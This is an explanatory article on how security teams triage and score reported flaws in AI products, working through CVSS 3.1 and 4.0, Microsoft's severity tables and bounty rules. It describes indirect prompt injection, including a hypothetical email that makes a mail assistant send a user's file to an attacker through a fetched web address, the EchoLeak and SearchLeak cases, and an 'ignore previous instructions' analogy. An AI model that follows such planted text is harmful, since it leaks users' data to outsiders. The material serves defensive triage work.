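# Rating the severity of security findings in AI systems, and telling vulnerabilities from design decisions

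## How a reported flaw in an AI product reaches a decision

Software companies regularly receive reports from people who have found ways to misuse their products. Security teams triage these reports, which means checking each one, deciding whether it describes a real flaw and how serious the flaw is, and finding someone to deal with it. Triage is harder for AI products, partly because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and partly because the harm often comes from features that the maker built on purpose and that customers want. Engineers can therefore agree on everything that happened in an incident and still disagree about whether the product has a flaw.

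The workload is also growing. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes (firms pay outsiders to report flaws), counted 222% more valid reports of AI vulnerabilities than two years before. HackerOne (2025) had already announced a rise of 210%, so either growth has since slowed sharply or the two editions measure different things. Across all kinds of software, firms on the platform cut their average time to resolve a report from 135 days to 62. Their backlog of valid reports still grew by 131%, so they cannot treat every report as urgent.

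### The vocabulary of triage

A *finding* is a reported behaviour of a product that may matter for security and that no one has judged yet. If a customer reports that a shop's chatbot gave out a stranger's home address, that is a finding, even if it later turns out that the model made up the address.

A *weakness* is a type of flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, numbers each type. For example, sending sensitive data across a network unencrypted is number 319. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in an actual product that someone can exploit to break a security policy, written or implicit. A router that sends its administrator's password unencrypted has a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the bodies that number publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, contains a similar but longer formal definition.

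*Severity* is how bad the technical consequences would be if someone exploited the finding. *Risk* also takes into account the likelihood of an attack and the value of what a particular installation holds. A flaw that lets a stranger read every file on a server is severe on any server, but it carries little risk on a laboratory machine full of dummy data and a great deal on a hospital's records server. A vendor can usually judge severity but often cannot judge risk, because it does not know what its customers have stored.

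Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text. An *agent* is an AI system that also takes actions, using tools such as mail, files, web requests or code. For example, when someone asks a travel assistant for a weekend in Lisbon, it searches for flights, fills in the booking form and pays.

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. It can happen because trusted commands and untrusted material both reach the model as text through the same channel. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, compares it to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and also tells the clerk to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, a kind of request that a model might follow even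 though no clerk would.

In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the text into the product. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose user, instead of entering a sentence to translate, enters an instruction to ignore the app's directions and print something else. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will later read for someone else. IBM's example is a forum post with instructions for language models to direct their users to a phishing site. When someone asks for a summary of the forum, the summary recommends the attacker's page.

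A *jailbreak* is input with which a user gets a model to produce content its maker wants it to refuse, for instance by asking for weapon instructions in the form of a short story. Schneier and Raghavan count the short story as prompt injection, while IBM treats jailbreaking as a different technique. IBM's usage is more useful to a triage team because it separates cases that harm different people. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot receives what they asked for, and anyone harmed is outside the conversation, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is the user.

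Vendors make a similar distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Only 18% of the vendors had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that took a position, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 27% accepted jailbreaks, and 17% accepted hallucinations, or false statements produced by a model. HackerOne counted a 455% rise in valid reports of misinformation, so some of the growth in "AI vulnerabilities" comes from things that many vendors would not call vulnerabilities.

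Specialists dispute whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability, but they worry about it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked it first in its August 2026 list of the main dangers in language-model applications, for the third year running. It would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says teams work hard to stop such attacks, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the threat.

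### A mail assistant that gives away a file

A hypothetical mail assistant can read a user's inbox and files and fetch web addresses. An outsider emails the user, who then asks the assistant only for a summary of the inbox.

The assistant reads the outsider's email along with the rest. Text in that email gets it to open one of the user's files, put the contents in a web address, and fetch the address. A web address can include data at the end, as a search site's address includes the query, and the server receives the full address. The outsider controls that server, so fetching the address sends them the file's contents. This happens without the user opening an attachment or clicking a link.

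The people who found the attack tried it 40 times. It worked in 12 of the trials, which is 30%.

This is an indirect prompt injection against an agent. Whether it is also a vulnerability, and how severe, nobody has yet decided.

### From report to disclosure

The finder of a flaw may be an outside researcher or a member of an internal red team, a group of employees who attack their own company's products. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person is often both. (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a process for limiting what attackers can gain while the vendor works on a remedy.) A red team reports within the company, but an outside researcher needs a channel for reports, and Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors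 offered none. In that case, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, an organisation such as CERT/CC that helps the parties deal with each other.

The decision depends in large part on what the report contains. Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* call for the type of issue, the product and version, any special configuration, step-by-step instructions that work on a fresh installation, a proof of concept, and an account of how an attacker could use the flaw. The company is warier of reports from penetration tests, in which a firm hires testers to attack its own systems. It wants customers to verify those results first, because automated scanners often raise false alarms and many of the issues turn out to be configuration issues.

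At the vendor, the report goes to a response team, usually called a product security incident response team (PSIRT). The team first has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability and try to reproduce the behaviour. The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* from FIRST, an international association of such teams, lists these as separate services, and Microsoft does them in that order. Its triage staff compare the report with the company's definition of a vulnerability, typically within two business days, and may do so before anyone at the company has seen the attack work. If the report meets the definition, a case manager takes over, and the team spends between a few days and two weeks reproducing the behaviour and judging its severity.

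The mail assistant would first cause trouble when an engineer tried to reproduce the flaw. An engineer who sends the email once and asks for a summary will see nothing go wrong about seven times in ten. Unless the report gave the number of trials, the engineer could in good faith close the report as mistaken. Reproduction is slow even for ordinary software. The security leaders HackerOne surveyed put the average time to validate a critical finding at 30 hours.

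Next the team rates the finding, perhaps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that yields a score from 0 to 10, or with the vendor's own table. At Microsoft, findings rated important or critical go on to the product engineers. The case manager closes those rated low or moderate and those judged to be "by design", so these two different judgments have the same practical result. A closed case then shows as "Complete" in the reporter's portal, though Microsoft warns that this does not mean anyone has fixed the flaw. The company may still take the report into account in a future release.

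When a serious flaw stays in a product, an executive with the authority to accept the risk on the company's behalf should take responsibility for the consequences and record that they accepted the risk. Evidence on how often this happens is thin. HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders covered the related question of who is held responsible when an AI system gets a security decision wrong. In 39% of organisations the chief information security officer is blamed, and only 10% have a formal framework for who owns the decision.

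If the case passes the gate, product engineers develop the repair, which Microsoft describes as typically the longest stage. The result may be a patch, a workaround or advice to customers. CERT/CC calls the party that installs the fix the deployer. For a program on a customer's own machines, the deployer is the customer, while a company that hosts its product online is both vendor and deployer. If the maker of a hosted mail assistant knew what to change, it could update the assistant for every user in an afternoon.

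The next step is a retest to confirm the fix, which CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns to the reporter. This is sensible because the reporter knows the attack best and has no stake in declaring the flaw fixed. For the mail assistant, a single run in which the attack fails would prove very little, because the attack failed in most runs even before the fix.

Disclosure is the last step. The vendor, the reporter or a coordinator publishes an advisory, and the vulnerability may receive an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers. Many CNAs make the affected products, and others are researchers, national response teams or bug bounty providers. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists,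 and must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public.

The CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the product's maker, also has a right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root has to judge the matter itself. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA finds no vulnerability, the person who requested the identifier has to go through a dispute procedure. The maker of the mail assistant would therefore usually decide first whether its own product contains a vulnerability.

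### What the maker of the mail assistant has to decide

After receiving a report, the product's maker has to decide how severe the attack is, whether it exploits a defect or results from the design, and who must respond and how.

The facts support different severity ratings. An outsider can obtain a private file by sending an email, and the victim only has to ask for a summary. But the attack works only 30% of the time, and the file could be a payroll or a lunch menu. A rater has to decide whether to score the worst file the assistant can reach or a typical one, and whether the 30% success rate should lower the score at all when the outsider can send the email again.

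It is harder to say whether the product is defective. The maker meant the assistant to read mail, open files and fetch addresses, and it did all of these correctly, with no failed password check. The maker could argue that customers bought this combination of abilities and that a model which reads strangers' mail will sometimes act on it. The researcher would reply that no customer agreed to let the sender of an email choose which files are sent out. They disagree about a *security boundary*, the line between parties or components across which the maker promises to control access. If the maker promised, even implicitly, to keep senders of mail away from the user's files, the attack broke that promise. If not, the maker can call the behaviour a design decision with security consequences, although it still causes harm. The severity rating should be the same in both cases because the file is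 equally exposed.

Several parties could be responsible for acting, and each can argue that another should. The developer of the underlying model, which may be a different company, could train it to better resist such text. The assistant's engineers could stop it from fetching addresses it has built from a user's files, or make it ask the user first. A customer's administrator could turn off web access, but staff would lose a feature they rely on. An executive at the assistant's maker could accept the risk of the attack for now, in which case the record should include that person's name and reasons.

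## What a severity score measures, and how CVSS computes it

People can agree that the mail assistant's leak is severe without knowing how much risk it poses to a particular customer or how soon to repair it. *Priority* is the order in which a team works through its findings, and it depends on severity, risk and other factors, such as the cost of the repair or a legal deadline. For example, a severe flaw may never become the top priority if it is on a server that the company will scrap within days.

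CVSS measures the severity of a flaw. FIRST, which maintains the system, leaves the number of customers, the money lost in a breach and any threat to life out of the score. Vendors usually publish only the *base score*, which covers properties of a flaw that don't change over time or between customers. In version 3.1, raters can adjust this score with two sets of metrics. "Temporal" metrics raise it when an easy attack kit is in circulation and lower it when a patch comes out. "Environmental" metrics account for a customer's own protections and the importance of the affected system. FIRST recommends both adjustments but doesn't require them, so a customer who sorts flaws by base score alone ranks them by severity without accounting for these factors.

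Raters assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and how the target is set up. They also assume the reasonable worst case across all installations, so for the mail assistant they should assume that the file at stake is a sensitive one, such as the payroll file. But they should only count outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, so they shouldn't suppose that the payroll file also contains a password to the company's bank account.

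### The base metrics in version 3.1

The base score combines eight metrics. The rater judges each one by picking a value from a short list, and all but one have numerical weights.

| Metric | What the rater judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
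| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
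| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information gets out | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Raters record their choices in a *vector*, a string that pairs each metric's abbreviation with the first letter of the chosen value. For a network attack of low complexity, it begins AV:N/AC:L. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see which choices produced the score.

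### The formula

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores and other details to CVE records. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. It starts with the combined loss:

Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The impact depends on Scope:

- Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × Loss
- Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)^15

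The ease of attack is a product of four weights:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed. The maximum is 10, and the result rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores zero however easy it is to exploit. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

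Because the losses multiply, a second kind of damage adds less than the first. Total loss of confidentiality alone gives a Loss of 0.56, and total loss of all three gives 0.915. As a result, an attack that only steals data can score at most 7.5 with Scope Unchanged and 8.6 with Scope Changed, so it is never Critical in version 3.1, however much data the attacker takes.

The constants follow expert opinion quite closely, although they look arbitrary. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the scores with the nearest scoring systems that agree completely with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The comparison doesn't show whether the experts were right, and raters still have to choose the inputs.

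### Four scores for the mail assistant

The outsider attacks the mail assistant over a network and needs no account on it, so Attack Vector is Network and Privileges Required is None. The attack takes a private file, so Confidentiality is High in the worst case. It doesn't alter or interrupt anything, so Integrity and Availability are None. Attack Complexity is Low here, although a rater could dispute that because the attack fails 70% of the time.

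Suppose that the rater also chooses User Interaction Required and Scope Unchanged. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. The other combinations give these results:

| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction Required | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) |
| User Interaction None | 7.5 (High) | 8.6 (High) |

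Changing either judgement moves the finding from Medium to High. If a company passes only High and Critical findings to its engineers, that change could determine whether anyone fixes the flaw.

FIRST defines Required to mean that a user must act before the attacker can exploit the flaw. Someone has to ask for the summary, so a literal reading favours Required. But FIRST's own example is an attack that may work only while an administrator is installing an application. Asking for an inbox summary is much more common, and is what people buy a mail assistant to do. The victim doesn't open or approve anything from the attacker, who can send the email and reasonably expect a request within a day. If the assistant summarised the inbox every morning on a schedule, nobody would have to ask. A strict rater might still choose Required, because the definition also covers a process that a user started,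 and the user presumably switched the schedule on.

Scope depends on what FIRST calls a *security authority*, a mechanism, such as an operating system, that defines and enforces who may use which resources. Scope is Changed when a flaw in a component under one authority damages a component under another. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it has its own access rules.

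A rater could score Scope as Changed because the flaw is in the assistant but the harm falls on the file store, which has its own permissions and is also used by other programs. Unchanged is also defensible, since the assistant was acting for the user with the user's permissions, and the file store was right to let it in. The model is a poor choice of security authority because it cannot reliably enforce anything. The rater therefore has to work out which other component's authority covers the assistant, and an outsider may be unable to find out how the maker of a hosted product has arranged its permissions.

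The dispute about design also affects the severity score through Scope. A rater who believes a security boundary separates the sender of an email from the user's files has a reason to choose Changed, which adds about a point even though the files are no more exposed.

### EchoLeak, a real case with two scores

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a record of a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. The flaw's finders named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could read the email as background material, follow the instructions and leak internal data.

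*Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), by the security company Field Effect, reports that the data at risk included chat histories and documents. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and there was no evidence of real attacks. Customers didn't need to do anything, so the flaw had no priority for them despite its Critical score.

The record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contains two different scores:

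| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

The remaining values are identical. Microsoft's score came with the record on 11 June, and the database's analysts added theirs on 10 July, according to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) gives the analysts' reasons. They found no effect on integrity, and they could not tell whether Scope changed, because nothing identified a security boundary that the attack crossed.

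Microsoft's rating is Critical only because it combines Scope Changed with a Low loss of integrity. The formula gives 8.6 for Scope Changed with no loss of integrity, and 8.2 for Scope Unchanged with a Low loss.

Both scorers chose None for User Interaction, even though the victim had to be using Copilot. A team rating the mail assistant could cite that as a precedent and would then have to choose between 7.5 and 8.6. But it is only one case, and neither scorer published a reason for choosing None.

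The GCVE record also includes a separate estimate of likelihood. On 16 November 2026, the estimated chance that someone would observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of vulnerabilities. A customer should be careful with that number too, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers a year and a half earlier.

### How often two scorers disagree

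EchoLeak is one of 40 Microsoft records in NIST's comparison. Microsoft and NIST agreed on 263 of the 320 metric values, or 82%, but they agreed on all eight metrics for only eight records. They never differed on Attack Vector. They differed on User Interaction in seven records, on Privileges Required and Availability in ten each, and on Scope in 13, more than on any other metric. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed for 13 flaws, and NIST agreed on one of them.

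The share of matching metrics is a poor predictor of the gap between the final scores. Microsoft and NIST disagreed on half the metrics for CVE-2025-29814, yet the formula gives 9.3 for Microsoft's choices and 8.8 for NIST's, because the differences largely cancel out. On EchoLeak they disagreed on only two metrics, but their scores differed by 1.8 points. That gap is more than four times the largest error NIST measured in the formula, so a team that wants more consistent scores should work on how its raters choose the values.

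These figures come from one vendor and a small set of flaws. They also mix differences of judgement with differences of information. NIST's analysts often explained a value by saying that the vendor had listed no limiting factors, which suggests that they were working from public descriptions. The public description of EchoLeak is a single sentence. Microsoft presumably knew more about the product than it published, and some of the disagreements might have disappeared if it had published more detail. The comparison therefore can't show how often two colleagues with the same information would disagree.

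### Fewer second opinions

Such comparisons will become harder. Until April 2026, NIST gave every CVE record its own severity score, even when the CNA that submitted the record had already supplied one. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer do this routinely, although anyone can request a separate score by email. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even though it added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

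According to SC Media, NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Records of other flaws stay in the database, but NIST does not automatically score them, so they may have no score if the CNA didn't provide one.

If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, readers would probably see only the company's score of 9.3. The CNA is often the product's maker, so this gives vendors more influence over how serious their own flaws appear. Vendors' scores aren't necessarily more lenient, and Microsoft's score for EchoLeak was the higher of the two. But without a second score to compare, readers can't as easily notice when a score depends on a disputed judgement.

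### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST released a new version of CVSS in November 2023 that drops the Scope metric. According to an explanation on Vulners, a vulnerability database, the metric was unclear and vendors had scored it inconsistently. NIST's comparison with Microsoft fits that account well.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces Scope with two sets of ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. One set covers the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and the other covers any *subsequent systems* affected as a result. For the mail assistant, a rater still has to decide whether the user's files belong to the assistant or to a separate system, but the decision is easier to check because the vector records where the rater thinks the damage occurred.

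User Interaction now has three values. None means only the attacker takes part. Passive covers limited, involuntary involvement, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active means the victim does something specific and deliberate, such as dismissing a security warning. Asking for an inbox summary easily fits Passive, so version 4.0 largely settles the argument over that metric.

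Another new metric, Attack Requirements, covers part of what version 3.1 included in Attack Complexity. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences that an attacker has to get around, such as a secret key. Attack Requirements covers conditions that arise from the way the system happens to be running, such as a race between two processes that an attacker may need several attempts to win.

Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings of combinations of values. It labels a score CVSS-B if it uses base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental information. The labels should make it harder to pass off a base score as a full assessment. Adoption has been slow. The EchoLeak record, for example, appeared 19 months after the new version and has only version 3.1 scores.

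### What CVSS cannot express about AI systems

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, used CVSS version 3.1 to assess a hypothetical healthcare assistant built on a language model. They drew trees of the steps an attacker could take to manipulate medical advice, leak patient records or block access to the service. They based each step's exploitability values on a comparable published vulnerability, or on an analogy where none existed.

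Nagaraja and Bahsi had trouble scoring attacks specific to AI services. An attacker can flood a model with prompts to run up its operator's bill, or make an agent call its own tools in a loop. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for either, so they approximated them with the ordinary exploitability metrics, and quite different attacks received similar values. They also cite Bahar and Wazan (2024), who found that the metrics varied too little between individual attacks on language models to be useful.

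Many of the attack paths in the healthcare study scored about 7.5. Stealing a user's session and extracting the model's training data both got that score, although they require different repairs. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that this clustering is weaker evidence against CVSS than it looks. They mostly assumed a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction, gave each goal one High impact, and kept Scope Unchanged. Those values always produce 7.5, so ordinary web flaws with the same properties would get the same score. The flooding and looping attacks are a more fundamental problem for CVSS, since no choice of values describes them properly.

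*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports very low CVSS scores for some attacks that use *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. Its main test set had 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. Under CVSS 4.0, skills that exposed data averaged 1.84 and those with supply-chain problems, such as fetching unsafe code while running, averaged 2.30, both in the Low band. Prompt injection averaged 3.57, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants lasting instructions in an agent's memory, averaged 4.54.

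Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS misses harm that lies in natural-language instructions. It has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent, or for how much more dangerous a skill becomes in combination with others. Both gaps are real, but the average scores are weak evidence for the conclusion because a language model assigned the metric values. CVSS does have a metric for loss of confidentiality, which covers stolen data, so an average of 1.84 for data exposure probably means that the model rated this loss as low or none for many of those skills. A human rater might have scored them much higher.

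CVSS also fits a malicious skill poorly, because it rates flaws in products, and such a skill is more like malware, which does exactly what its author intended. The mail assistant is a better test of CVSS, which describes the theft of a single file reasonably well. But if the reported attack took one file and did nothing else, the vector would be the same whether the assistant could only read files or could also send money. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is intended to address this by raising a CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

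## How vendors rate findings by their impact

Some vendors rate findings with a *bug bar*, a published table used instead of a formula. The rater identifies the type of flaw and what an attacker could achieve with it, then looks up the level in the table. In Microsoft's table for Windows, for example, a flaw that lets an anonymous outsider run code on a server is Critical, and one that crashes a photo viewer until someone restarts it is Low. The levels in between are Important and Moderate. Because the vendor has already made the hard comparisons, two raters who agree on the facts should usually reach the same level.

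Bug bounty platforms use such tables too. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* rates applications P2, the second-highest priority, when their language model has more permissions or autonomy than intended. The mail assistant would not qualify, because its maker intended all of its permissions.

A table covers only what its writers foresaw, and the vendor can change it. An early supplement to Microsoft's bug bar (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) included data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Microsoft's 2023 classification for AI systems had a category for it, but the current one does not. In September 2025 the company also removed the category from its bounty awards. Anyone who publishes a rating from a bug bar should therefore give the table's date.

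### Prompt injection in Microsoft's table

Under its current classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its impact. An injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to do something, such as click a link.

An attack that only influences what the model writes comes below these. The rows run from worst to mildest, so it is Moderate at most. An example would be an email that makes the assistant leave a meeting out of its summary. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays the finder $1,000 for a complete report of a Moderate manipulation and nothing for a Low one.

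The ranking follows from Microsoft's (2025) distinction between manipulating a model's output and the security harm that may result. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the AI table in 2023, similarly states that inserting text into a prompt can be a vulnerability if the text makes the model do a completely different task, but not if the text is merely irrelevant.

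The distinction is hard to apply when the output itself can lead the user into an attack. In IBM's example of the forum post that leads to a phishing page, the model has only written text, which suggests the lowest row. But a user who follows the link may lose a password, and then the row for attacks that need a click fits better.

Microsoft's published ratings don't always match the table either. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. According to The Next Web, one click on a link to a real Microsoft address could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files. The table rates an attack that needs a click as Important, but Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw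 a CVSS score of 6.5, which is Medium, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Microsoft may have rated SearchLeak Critical for at least two reasons. The company also considers how easy an attack is, and this one needed only a single click on a trusted address. Its raters may also have used the table for online services, which is based on the sensitivity of the data and lists missing access controls as Critical when they expose another customer's sensitive data. A customer who prioritized findings by CVSS score would have put SearchLeak in the middle of the queue instead of at the top, where Microsoft's rating would have placed it.

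### Attacks that infer secrets from a model

An attacker can sometimes work out confidential information by questioning a model and studying its answers. Microsoft rates these attacks by how confidential the information is:

| What the attacker infers | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
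| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown detail of a training record the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| What another user typed or sent to the model | Important | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Critical | Important | Low |

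Microsoft classifies payment details and customer data as Highly Confidential, and unpublished source code typically as Confidential. General data is business information not meant for the public, such as a postcode that isn't linked to a person. Surprisingly, Microsoft also lists real-time location data as General, although a stalker could do a lot of harm with it.

Microsoft counts an inference attack as a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". Some threshold is needed because anyone can guess. Suppose that a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, and an attacker has a list of names, half of which are in the training data. An attacker who correctly tells whether a person is in the data 52% of the time has learned almost nothing about anyone on the list, while one who is right 99% of the time has in effect learned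 the patients' diagnoses. Microsoft doesn't set a figure, so the triage team has to decide how accurate an attack must be to count as a vulnerability.

The last row of the table is also debatable. It rates copying a confidential model as Critical but reconstructing a patient's record from the model's training data as only Important, which the patient would probably consider too low. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors readily accept reports of model theft because their own intellectual property is at stake. Google, by contrast, offers more for reports of sensitive data theft (up to $15,000) than of model theft (up to $5,000), according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

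### What Microsoft leaves unrated

A *system prompt* is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before any user types anything. In 2023, Microsoft listed extracting one as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on what the prompt contained, but it no longer considers this a vulnerability. Microsoft hasn't explained the change, but the likely reason is that the model uses the prompt in every conversation and can't be relied on to keep it secret. A developer who puts a password in the prompt is therefore responsible for exposing it.

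Microsoft does not assign a severity level to harmful content, however dangerous it is. It lists eleven categories, including hate speech, election falsehoods and help with weapons, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. The decision depends on context, such as how detailed the answer was and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and leaves open the possibility of adding levels later. Its existing levels would be hard to extend to harmful content, because they are based on what an attacker does to another user's data or account, and some harmful content may not involve a vulnerability.

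The Copilot programme typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. For example, someone who gets their own chatbot to ignore its instructions changes only their own conversation. In 2023 Microsoft asked people to report these injections through the product's feedback channel, as they would any other bug that doesn't affect security.

A finder who isn't paid may still have found a real vulnerability. Microsoft also tends not to pay for types of flaw it is already trying to fix across its products, or for flaws someone else has already reported.

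### When a flaw combines with intended behaviour

In its table for Windows, Microsoft rates a vulnerability at a more serious class if combining it with "By-Design behavior" (things the product does on purpose) can produce a vulnerability of that class.

Suppose a flaw lets a stranger read one configuration file that contains an administrator's password, and the system by design lets anyone with that password run commands from anywhere. The flaw alone only discloses information, but Microsoft would rate it by its result, which is that a stranger can run commands. This rule stops a product team from arguing that the last step doesn't count because the system was working correctly.

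The rule would help the finders of the mail assistant attack, because it would assign the severity level for stolen data rather than for altered output. In the attack, the assistant follows an outsider's text, which on its own only influences its output. It then opens a file and fetches a web address, both of which its maker designed it to do. The AI table gives the same level without the rule, since Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its eventual impact.

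But the rule applies only if there is already a vulnerability. If the maker maintains that following text in emails is also part of the design, the rule doesn't make a combination of intended behaviours a vulnerability.

### Where the mail assistant belongs

The mail assistant case most naturally fits among the prompt injections that steal another user's data. As in CVSS, its rating depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. If it does, the rating is Important, and if not, Critical. Microsoft's examples are "zero click" for no interaction and "one or more clicks" for some. The victim doesn't click on anything, which favours Critical but doesn't settle the matter. The Windows table doesn't help, because there Microsoft says only that ordinary actions such as previewing mail are not "extensive" interaction, and in the AI table even slight interaction affects the rating.

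Less depends on the answer than in CVSS, because Microsoft's engineers receive Important and Critical findings alike.

The prompt injection row is a better choice than the row for extracting another user's input, which has a maximum of Important, because the assistant sends the file's contents directly to the outsider, who doesn't have to infer them from the model's answers. A rater might still choose the extraction row, because the file's contents become part of the model's input once the assistant opens the file, and Microsoft gives the similar example of a crafted input that makes a model reveal someone else's input.

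The prompt injection rows don't distinguish between a payroll file and a lunch menu. This may be deliberate, since both are customer data, which Microsoft classes as Highly Confidential. The rows also don't include a success rate. A rater could consider the 28 failures in the 40 trials under ease of exploitation, but Microsoft doesn't say whether they should lower the severity level, or by how much.

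The choice of type also affects the reward. If the mail assistant were covered by the Copilot programme, a complete report of a Critical flaw would earn $8,000 if classed as model manipulation or $12,000 if classed as information disclosure, and Microsoft pays the higher amount when both apply. Code injection of the same severity earns $30,000. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount, so a complete report of an Important flaw would earn more than an incomplete report of a Critical one.

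### Where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Like Microsoft, it bases payments on the effect of an attack, but it also considers the product affected. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000, before any bonus, for a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that lets an attacker steal sensitive data from a flagship or standard product. The maximum for data theft from less prominent products is $10,000.

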